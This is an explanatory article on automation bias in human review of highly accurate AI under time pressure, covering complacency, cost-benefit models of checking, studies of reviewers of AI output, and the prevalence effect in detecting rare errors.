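# Automation bias in human review of highly accurate AI under time pressure

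## What is automation bias in the review of AI output?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, even when contrary evidence is available. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying how people use cockpit computers. It now matters to any organisation that has a person check an AI system's output before it takes effect, because this review protects people only if the reviewer really checks. Reviewers tend to check less when the system is nearly always right and they are short of time, so they can approve a rare error that does serious harm.

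### Four outcomes of a review

For example, a radiologist might check chest scans for signs of lung cancer after software has drawn a box around every spot it classes as suspicious. If the software finds nothing, it leaves the scan unmarked, which amounts to a verdict of "normal". The radiologist looks at the scan, keeps or changes the software's result, and signs. Each scan then ends in one of four ways.

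| | She keeps the result | She changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | Right output accepted: the box surrounds a real tumour and she orders a biopsy | Right output overturned: she takes the boxed tumour for a blood vessel and dismisses it |
| The AI was wrong | Wrong output accepted: there is a tumour but no box, and she signs the scan off as normal | Wrong output caught: she finds the tumour on the unmarked scan and reports it |

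Two rates describe how well she reviews. Her detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that she catches. Her wrong override rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones. It takes both figures to judge her, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error and spoil every correct result along the way. (On a task with more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also reject a wrong output and put another wrong answer in its place, so noticing an error and repairing it can come apart.)

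The detection rate and the wrong override rate are hard to measure because someone has to know the right answers. The overall acceptance rate, meaning the share of outputs that the reviewer leaves unchanged, is easier to measure but nearly useless as a guide to quality. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 scans and gets 990 right. One radiologist changes ten results, fixing eight of the ten errors and spoiling two correct outputs. Her detection rate is 80%, her wrong override rate is about 0.2%, and four results are wrong after her review. Her colleague also changes ten results, but all ten were correct, so his detection rate is zero and twenty results are wrong after his review. Accepting every output would have left only ten wrong. Both radiologists have an acceptance rate of 99%, as would a reviewer who fixed all ten errors and changed nothing else.

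### Names for what goes wrong

A wrong output can get past a reviewer for quite different reasons, and researchers do not always use the same words for them.

Over-reliance, the broadest term, means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, whatever the cause. The radiologist who signs off a scan as clear when the software has missed a tumour has over-relied on the software, whether she was careless, exhausted or unlucky.

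Automation bias is narrower, because it concerns how she reached her conclusion. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Last year's scan might be one click away and would show the radiologist that the spot has grown. If she leaves it closed because the software drew no box, she is taking that shortcut.

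Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as with the unmarked tumour. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the bias is reportedly strongest in this situation, when the machine classifies a case as normal. A commission error is following wrong machine advice, as when the software boxes a harmless scar and she sends the patient for a biopsy although earlier scans show the same scar unchanged for years. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an example from cardiology. Clinicians accepted computer readings of heart traces that wrongly identified atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and some patients then received heart drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

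A reviewer can accept an AI's error without showing automation bias. Suppose the software labels a spot benign. The radiologist opens two earlier scans, measures the spot, asks a colleague, and finds that the evidence is evenly balanced. She accepts the label, and months later the spot turns out to be cancer. The miss lowers her detection rate, and it counts as over-reliance if the term covers every accepted error. But she looked for other evidence and found nothing that clearly contradicted the label. Since the software is right 99 times in 100, accepting its label was reasonable. A study that only counts accepted errors can't distinguish her from a colleague who never opened the earlier scans. Researchers would need to know what each radiologist looked at, or use a task in which the contrary evidence is clear.

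Complacency is checking a machine less often or less closely than the situation calls for. Late in a shift, the radiologist starts looking only inside the boxes. If the software is right on every scan that evening, her complacency doesn't show in the results, and this may continue for weeks. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift.

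Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) found that some researchers stress their different causes, while others see the same lapses of attention and judgement behind both. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction seems worth keeping for the review of AI output, because a reviewer can avoid complacency by looking at everything on the screen and still discount what she sees in favour of the AI's answer.

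The last term is negative consultation, in which a person changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after wrong machine advice. For example, the radiologist correctly writes "suspicious", sees the software's result of "benign", and edits her report. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned correct decisions in this way in 6% of cases. The change can feel like an improvement to the person making it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose and their sense of effort fell even in cases where a correct answer became incorrect.

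Researchers can observe a negative consultation only if they recorded the person's judgement before showing the AI's answer. If a reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming a view, anchoring, the pull of an answer seen earlier on a later judgement, may cause the same error, but researchers have no first judgement to compare with the final one.

### From control rooms to language models

The concern predates the term "automation bias". Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where automatic systems had taken over the controls and a human operator stayed on to monitor them. The company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this task impossible. When a computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator cannot follow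 its steps in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should determine which results to accept.

Several of Bainbridge's other observations apply about as well to a review queue as to a control room. Operators stop monitoring effectively once a system has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does little to fix this, since a person can copy out figures without taking them in. An operator who has to act quickly acts on minimum information, because it takes time to understand what the plant is doing. Skills also fade without practice, and she called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in human training.

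Her paper is an argument with little data of its own, and it describes an operator watching displays on which almost nothing happens. A radiologist gets a new scan every few minutes and has to act on each one. Her point about fading attention may therefore apply only partly to radiologists, but the problem of asking a weaker judge to check a stronger one applies fully.

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka tested this kind of worry in experiments, working with NASA's Ames Research Center. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes flight computers that had begun to diagnose faults and recommend responses as well as fly the aircraft. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a test with 80 students on a simple flight simulation. The students tracked a target with a joystick, reported their position at points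 on a map, and pressed buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed the wrong instructions about four times out of six. Yet they did better overall, with roughly 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for unaided students. An organisation that looked only at the total would have correctly concluded that the aid helped, but would not have noticed that its users had become far worse at catching the events the aid missed.

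Two features of the design make this good evidence for automation bias in particular. People without the aid hardly missed anything, so ordinary inattention does not explain the misses. Skitka's team had also told the aided students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so ambiguous evidence does not explain them either. The students put the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was really 94%, yet they relied on it more than their own estimate would suggest. They were undergraduates earning course credit, and the size of the effect could be quite different in people who review for a living.

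In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it. They traced disuse mostly to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rarely the dangerous condition occurs. If it is rare enough, most alarms will be false even from a decent detector, so people learn to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating whatever they can without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving people with whatever tasks remain. This is close to Bainbridge's complaint.

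*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In a review queue, misuse shows up as a low detection rate, while disuse can show up as a high wrong override rate. A remedy for misuse can easily produce disuse.

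Medical researchers took up the idea as hospitals adopted clinical decision support, software that offers diagnoses, warnings or treatment advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare. They found that most studies showed better overall performance with such software, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it can introduce. Skitka's simulator research had shown the same pattern. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied the bias in the use of software that alerts doctors to prescribing errors.

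A language model that summarises a patient's file can leave out an allergy, which invites an omission error, or invent a dose, which invites a commission error. Skitka's students could check the aid against a reliable gauge a few centimetres away, whereas the reader of a summary has to open the file and search. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent prose makes people more credulous, because assured wording can convey more confidence than the content deserves, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. There is stronger evidence that automation bias occurs with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model influenced physicians' diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong.

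### What "highly accurate" and "time pressure" mean

A system is highly accurate if its reviewer sees errors only occasionally. Skitka's aid is at the low end of this range, with roughly one silent failure in every 17 events. At 99% accuracy, the reviewer sees one error in a hundred items, and at 99.9%, one in a thousand, which may be less than one a week. Such a system may also be better at the task than the reviewer. Rare errors are also harder to catch, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

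A reviewer is under time pressure when they have less time for an item than an independent check would take. A deadline, a long queue or other duties can cause this. Two minutes may be enough to decide whether a box on a scan surrounds a blood vessel, but far too little to compare a summary with the forty pages it summarizes. Romeo and Conti report from earlier reviews that time pressure makes automation bias more likely, and that undue trust grows as the machine's output becomes harder to verify, so the two conditions probably make each other worse.

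Accuracy is an average over cases, so it doesn't show how serious the errors are. One system might be wrong on ten scans in 1,000, each time because it flagged a harmless scar that a second look would rule out. Another might be wrong on only two, both of them missed cancers. The second system is more accurate, at 99.8% against 99%, but most patients would prefer the first. A reviewer's detection rate has the same limitation, since someone who catches eight errors out of ten may have missed the two serious ones.

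Even the worst errors can look reliable on the screen. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable system that is given a case unlike those in its training data. The system may return, without warning, a confident but wrong estimate that the risk of cancer is low. A busy clinician who has seen it be right many times may then stop considering other possibilities.

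## Why do people check a system less when it is usually right?

Checking takes time, and the more accurate a system is, the more of that time goes to confirming that it was right. Suppose a clerk approves payments that an AI prepares from invoices. If she checks every payment against the original invoice, she might find a mistake in one payment out of twenty with a poor system and one out of a thousand with a good one. She has less reason to check the good system, so some of the drop in checking is reasonable, but it is hard to say how much.

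### When a check pays

A check is worth making when it saves more, on average, than it costs:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose it costs a company $2 of a clerk's time to check a payment by opening the invoice, that this exposes 80% of mistakes, and that a typical mistake loses $500. If the AI gets 5% of payments wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20 on average. If the AI gets 0.1% wrong, a check saves only $0.40 on average, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is an error rate of 0.5%, and below that the company is better off if the clerk stops checking.

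The answer changes if the AI occasionally accepts a forged invoice and prepares a $50,000 payment to a fraudster. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check is then worth $40, and it would pay for itself until such errors fell to one in 20,000. High accuracy alone therefore does not justify skipping a check, because the size of the loss matters just as much.

But the company bears the $50,000 loss. The clerk might face an awkward meeting and some risk to her job, which together might be as bad for her as losing perhaps $500, or 1% of the company's loss. She still has to do the work of checking, and her manager may count how many payments she gets through. The last column of this table shows what a check is worth to her if she bears 1% of every loss.

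| Chance the payment is wrong | Loss from a mistake | Cost of a check | Worth of a check to the company | Worth of a check to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $2 | $20 | $0.20 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $2 | $0.40 | $0.004 |
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $2 | $40 | $0.40 |

In the last row, the company wants every payment checked, but the clerk has no reason of her own to check any. She would have to bear at least 5% of the loss before a check was worth $2 to her. She would behave the same way if she knew every number in the table, and she hasn't misjudged the AI or lost concentration. People also check because they are conscientious, which the model leaves out. The gap in incentives is wider still when the harm falls on someone outside the organisation, such as a patient.

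The rule leaves out the damage a check can do. A reviewer who looks hard at a correct output sometimes decides it is wrong, and with an accurate system she could make that mistake on nearly every item. If the clerk spoils one correct payment in every 200 she checks, and each costs $100 to sort out, these errors cost about $0.50 per payment checked. That is more than the $0.40 she saves on ordinary mistakes at an error rate of 0.1%, so checking would lose money even if her time were free.

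She also has to estimate *p*, and her experience is a poor guide. A system that makes one mistake in 1,000 payments has a 37% chance of processing the next 1,000 without any. She can also count only the mistakes she finds. If she checks one payment in five and finds 80% of the mistakes in those, she finds 16% of all mistakes, and a system that is right 99% of the time will seem to her to be right 99.8% of the time. That seems to justify checking even less, which means she finds even fewer mistakes. Complaints from suppliers might correct her impression, but they can take months and may go to someone else.

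The same reasoning also misleads people when no computer is involved. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. Track workers had walked back from a job safely while trains were still running, and after lunch they assumed they could do it again. That walk was the most recent evidence they had, but a single safe walk is almost no evidence about the risk of a rare accident.

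### Reliability and monitoring in the laboratory

Psychologists began to measure the effect of reliability on monitoring in the early 1990s. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

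After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, while those using automation with changing reliability caught about four-fifths. When participants only had to monitor the automation, they caught failures very efficiently whatever its reliability.

The cost-benefit rule predicts the result for people who only monitored. Someone who is steering and managing fuel has to neglect one of those jobs to look at a gauge, whereas someone with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by looking. The difference between the constant and changing reliability conditions is harder to explain with this rule. Some people in the constant condition had automation that performed badly throughout, so they had good reason to keep watching. People seem to settle into a level of monitoring when reliability stays the same, even if that level is wrong.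 The changes may have kept the others alert, or may have taught them that automation that was performing well could get worse.

The 1993 experiments mainly show an effect of constant reliability, though they are often cited as proof that high reliability makes people complacent. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) address the question more directly in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. They found that people caught fewer failures as a system became more reliable, and that people who trusted the system more monitored it less well. Monitoring was also worse with displays that took more mental work to read, as one would expect if people save effort by checking less when checking is harder.

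However, a more reliable system fails less often, so the prevalence effect also applies. A low detection rate on a very reliable system could therefore mean that people looked less, or that they looked just as often but missed the errors. Researchers need some record of where people looked to distinguish the two.

### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, two specialists in how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that experiments of this kind had not shown complacency. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time. How often to check each one depends on how often faults occur there, how long they stay visible, how serious a miss would be and what else needs attention. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds, and the best balance across all the operator's tasks is to check that gauge every 20 seconds. An operator who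 follows this schedule perfectly will still miss half the faults.

Moray and Inagaki consider a person complacent only if she looks at the system less often than the best rate. If she looks more often, she is too sceptical and her other work suffers. If a system never failed, the best rate would be zero, and someone who ignored it would be doing the job well. Moray and Inagaki also thought that calling people "complacent" misplaced the blame. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

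Their objection means that missed failures alone don't show complacency. Judging whether someone is complacent requires first calculating the best rate of checking. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* gives such a calculation for a flight simulation with one automated task. In that simulation, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. Under the simple rule for the clerk, by contrast, a lower error rate always makes a check worth less, so the optimum seems to depend a good deal on the details of a task.

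The model's developers then applied it to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than they could have, which counts against the idea that they were behaving optimally. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which counts against the idea that they were growing complacent, since complacency should have made it less efficient.

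*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on automated decision aids, compares people's performance with the best possible performance in a different task. Participants distinguished two kinds of stimulus with help from an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. They did better with the 85% and 96% aids than with the 60% aid, but fell well short of the best performance possible with those aids. They came closest to the best possible performance with the 60% aid, because a useless aid is best ignored, which takes little skill. Too little trust could also cause a shortfall like this, since a person who keeps second-guessing an aid that is right 96% of the time loses much of its benefit.

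Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, shifted the question from whether people monitor optimally to how they divide their attention. They reviewed the experiments on complacency and on automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and proposed that the two overlap. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People give their limited attention to the task that will visibly go wrong without it. Each stretch without a failure then strengthens this habit, so people can come to check the automation less without ever deciding to.

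On this account, attention can lapse even while a person is looking at the relevant information. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss experiments in which people looked at information that contradicted an aid and followed the aid anyway. The cost-benefit rule does not easily explain this behaviour. A clerk who decides not to open an invoice saves $2, but once she has opened it and is looking at the wrong amount, she has already spent most of that $2 and gains almost nothing by ignoring the error. She may still save some effort by not comparing the two figures carefully, but that saving is small, and it becomes a less plausible explanation the more obvious the contradiction is.

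The two accounts often predict similar behaviour, because a habit that forms when nothing goes wrong tends to produce roughly the amount of checking that a calculation would recommend. They predict different behaviour when circumstances change, for example when the clerk moves from paying small suppliers to paying large ones. If she is weighing the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake, and has something to lose, she should start opening invoices again, but she may carry on as before if her attention has drifted.

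### Reviewers of AI output

The laboratory participants watched gauges. In more recent studies, participants judge an AI's answers one at a time, which is closer to ordinary review work.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and randomly varied the quality of their AI recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, spent less time on each CV and were more likely to take the candidate it recommended. They also made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which suggests that expertise may not protect against them.

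The recruiters did worse with a better tool, but they weren't necessarily irrational. The same thing can happen to the clerk even if she calculates perfectly. At an error rate of 0.6% and a loss of $500 per mistake, a check is worth $2.40, which is more than the $2 of her time it takes. She therefore checks everything, finds 80% of the mistakes and lets through 12 in every 10,000 payments. At an error rate of 0.4%, a check is worth only $1.60, so she stops checking and lets through 40, more than three times as many. The company still comes out ahead, because it saves $20,000 of her time and loses only $14,000 more to mistakes, but an employer who cared only about accuracy would see a failure.

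Dell'Acqua's experiment is good evidence that better AI can lead people to reduce their effort so much that they do worse than they would with a weaker AI. Whether the recruiters saved too much effort depends on the consequences of a bad assessment and on who bears them.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tried to separate several possible causes of weak checking. They gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. With each table came a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the worker had to mark it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. They randomly varied three things:

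- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Workers who rejected a figure either had to type in the right one or could simply move on.
- Half the workers heard that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75.

The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

Workers who first saw three wrong figures in a row were no more likely to catch later errors than workers who first saw three correct ones. This is surprising if people adjust their checking to the system's record. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged each table on its own. But three figures are very few, so we can infer little from this about a reviewer who has seen a thousand correct outputs.

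Requiring a correction did change behaviour. Looking at the table took no more effort, but rejecting a figure did, so a worker who was unsure had a reason to accept it. Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. There was no difference in accuracy in a statistical model that adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Beck and colleagues emphasise the increase in accepted errors as a sign of mental shortcuts, but having to type in an answer seems to have discouraged careless rejections about as much as justified ones.

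The bonus had no consistent effect either, though it was a weak test. A typical worker had a one in ten chance of £0.75, or less than a penny per table. Many workers also could not have earned it by trying harder. They caught 82% of errors in which a digit was wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to see. In terms of the cost-benefit rule, these workers had a low *d*, and a larger reward for finding an error does not help someone who can't recognise it.

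Workers' attitudes to AI and automation predicted their performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers filled in a survey on them. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. More sceptical workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

This experiment does not show that an organisation with a highly accurate AI should hire sceptics. More than half of the measured figures were wrong, and those conditions favour suspicion. Out of 700 outputs in the proportions that Beck and colleagues used, a sceptic who corrected an extra 10% of wrong outputs and wrongly changed an extra 5% of correct ones would fix 40 more and spoil 15 more. Out of 1,000 outputs from a system that is 99% accurate, she would fix one more and spoil about 50 more. The researchers also could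 not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed from the others in ways that the survey missed.

Unlike the evidence above, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked real work over about seven months. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers could approve an agent's proposed change, ask for changes or just leave comments. The study compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews.

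The reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. The share of reviews that asked for changes fell by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

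These figures fit a picture of reviewers who stop paying attention. They would also fit reviewers who are looking at better code, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality. All four of the main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that this is not the whole story:

- Approval rose with the number of agent changes a person had reviewed, and hardly at all with the calendar date once they had allowed for that experience.
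- The typical size of a change stayed about the same, so the agents were not simply submitting smaller ones.
- Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

The comparison with human code rules out the possibility that reviewers became more lenient in general, but not that the agents improved, which would raise approval only of agents' code. The link with experience is stronger evidence against this explanation, because an update to the agents should affect new and experienced reviewers alike. Still, experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, and so receive better code. The size of a change does little to rule this out, because it is a poor indicator of whether the code works.

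Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, meaning that people respond less to something the more often they meet it. Their main reason is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rose most. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. Under the cost-benefit rule, however, a reviewer with good grounds for trust should inspect less. The number of comments is also an uncertain measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line of a correct code change may have nothing to write. Better code would therefore produce both more approvals and fewer comments.

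The typical delay between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time a change spent waiting for anyone to open it, so it does not show how long reviewers spent checking. The study is reasonable evidence that reviewers of AI code change their behaviour with experience, but much weaker evidence that they check too little. Reviewers also did not treat these agents as highly accurate, since most reviews did not result in approval, even at the end of the study.

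Eye tracking measures more directly what a reviewer examines. In a 2025 study in the journal *Radiology*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 breast scans with and without AI support. The AI scored how suspicious each scan was and marked suspicious areas. The radiologists were better at telling which scans showed cancer when they had AI support. They took about the same time overall, but they spent more of it on areas that contained a tumour or other abnormality and looked at less of the rest of the breast. Gommers suggested that the radiologists moved faster through normal scans because the low scores reassured them, and took a more careful second look when a score was high.

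This shift in attention makes sense on average, but it could be dangerous when the AI misses a cancer and gives the scan a low score, because the radiologist then has less reason to search the area where the cancer is. Half of the scans in the study showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in a screening programme, so the experiment can't show how radiologists would distribute their attention after weeks of almost entirely normal scans.

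### Telling economy of attention from bias

A reviewer who makes less effort is not necessarily biased, and the measures of effort that organisations can most easily collect, such as time spent, can be poor guides to who is catching errors. Beck and colleagues found that workers spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). In a simple comparison, workers who took longer over the whole task were hardly more accurate.

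Changing the stakes can help show whether a reviewer is sensibly saving effort. A clerk who is doing so will open the invoice for a $50,000 payment but approve a $500 payment to a familiar supplier without opening the invoice. If she treats both the same way, either she has stopped considering the amounts or she bears none of the loss from a mistake. Making her answerable for large mistakes would help distinguish these explanations. If she then starts checking large payments, the problem was her incentives.

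Another approach is to make checking almost effortless. If the relevant line of the invoice appears beside the payment and the clerk still approves a wrong amount, the effort of opening a file cannot be the reason. The students in Skitka's flight simulation were close to this situation, since they could see the gauges and did not think the aid especially reliable.

Some of the missed events might still be excusable. Students with the aid could expect it to announce most of the events that students without it had to notice for themselves, so each look at the gauges was less useful to them, and they were steering at the same time. This is a weaker excuse for following a wrong instruction, because the aid had already drawn the student's attention to a particular event and she only had to compare the instruction with the gauge. The strongest case of bias is a reviewer who sees clear contrary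 evidence and still accepts the output.

In ordinary review work, the most useful missing information is what happened to the outputs that people approved. For AI-written code, a second engineer could thoroughly examine a random sample of the changes each reviewer approved in their early and late months. If serious defects were no more common in the late sample, checking less was probably a sensible way to save time. If they were more common, the next step would be to compare the losses from the extra defects, to the software's users as well as the reviewers, with the value of the hours saved.

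## Why are rare errors missed more often than common ones?

Even a reviewer who checks every output can miss a larger share of the errors when errors are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from people searching pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in a jumble of overlapping, see-through objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did.

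Haste explains some of this increase, but even someone who searched every picture equally carefully would have a reason to report fewer tools when tools are rare.

### How rarity changes the best decision

Signal detection theory describes how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence. Suppose a radiologist mentally scores each scan for how suspicious it looks. Scans with cancer score higher on average than healthy ones, but the scores overlap because some tumours are faint and some harmless spots look alarming.

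Her results depend partly on her sensitivity and partly on her decision criterion, the score above which she reports cancer. Sensitivity, or d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread within a group. If she raises her criterion, she gives fewer false alarms but misses more cancers. Only a higher d', perhaps from better training or a sharper image, lets her reduce both kinds of error at once.

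The best criterion depends on how common cancer is and how much harm each kind of error does. She should report cancer when her score is at least this many times as likely to come from a scan with cancer as from a healthy one:

[(1 − π) / π] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Here π is the share of scans that show cancer, and the threshold is a likelihood ratio.

Suppose healthy scans score 0 on average and scans with cancer score 2, so d' is 2, and the two kinds of error are equally costly. If half of the scans show cancer, the threshold ratio is 1. That corresponds to a score of 1, midway between the averages. About 16% of scans with cancer score lower than that, so she misses 16% of cancers. If only 1% of scans show cancer, the ratio rises to 99. She now needs a score of about 3.3, well above that of a typical scan with cancer, and she misses about 90%. (If the scores in both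 groups follow bell curves of the same width, the best criterion is d'/2 plus the natural logarithm of the ratio divided by d'.)

| Scans with cancer | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold ratio | Cancers missed | Healthy scans wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 10 | 56% | 1.6% |

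This criterion misses 90% of cancers but produces the fewest total errors. In 10,000 scans with 100 cancers, she misses 90 and gives five false alarms, for a total of 95 errors. If she kept the criterion that suited the 50% case, she would miss only 16 cancers but would also send about 1,570 healthy patients for further tests. That would do more harm overall if a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary test. If a missed cancer is 99 times as bad, the threshold ratio falls back to 1 and the best criterion again misses only 16% of cancers. As cancer becomes rarer, a miss must be proportionally worse to justify the same criterion. If cancer becomes ten times rarer and a miss is still 99 times as bad, the best criterion misses more than half of the cancers.

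The same calculation applies to a reviewer looking for an AI's errors, with π now standing for the AI's error rate. Suppose the AI is 99% accurate and the reviewer's d' is 2. To catch 84% of its errors, she also has to object to 16% of its correct outputs. If she changes those outputs on the spot, her wrong override rate is 16% and she does far more harm than good. If she only opens the source file for a second look, a false alarm costs her a few minutes, and she can afford to be much more suspicious. (Whether those minutes are worth spending is the cost-benefit question from the previous section.)

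### How far people follow the formula

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which targets were rare and searches in which about half of the images contained one. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting them, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d') showed no reliable change. The criterion shifted more as prevalence fell further. There is much less doubt about the direction of the shift than about its average size, which may be an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

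People therefore adjust in the direction given by the formula, but it is harder to say whether they adjust enough. According to Caruso and colleagues, miss rates can rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets become rare. Suppose someone misses 10% of targets and gives false alarms on 10% of empty images when half the images contain a target. If prevalence drops to 2% and both errors are equally bad, her optimal miss rate under the formula is 59%, so by that standard people adjust too little.

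However, people appear to adjust slightly too much when the calculation starts from a lower false alarm rate, like the one in the tool search. Someone who missed 7% of tools and gave false alarms on 1% of empty pictures would have a d' of about 3.8, and should miss about 24% of tools when only 1% of pictures contain one. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 30%.

More importantly, the two errors are rarely equally harmful outside the laboratory. If missing a cancer is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test, a radiologist should shift her criterion much less than these calculations suggest. People do seem to respond to a target's value, since rewards reduced the prevalence effect in the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023). But professionals with a great deal at stake still show the effect. *Low Prevalence Search for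 Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 scans with cancer into the normal work of a breast screening service over six months. Readers missed more of these cancers than they did when cancers were common.

Not every clinical study finds an effect of prevalence. Kunar and colleagues cite one by David Gur's group in which changing the prevalence of chest abnormalities made almost no difference. But Gur's group measured the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every possible criterion. That area reflects sensitivity, so it could have stayed the same even if radiologists had become much less willing to report an abnormality.

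### Stopping too soon

The formula assumes that the radiologist has seen whatever is on the scan and only has to judge it. If she stops looking before her eyes reach the tumour, she can't judge it. Kunar and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which most misses of rare targets happened this way. Stopping early is usually a good strategy when targets are rare, because there is nearly always nothing to find.

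Expectations can also affect how people weigh evidence from the start. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, when targets are rare, people start a judgement closer to "not a target", so they need less evidence to settle on that answer.

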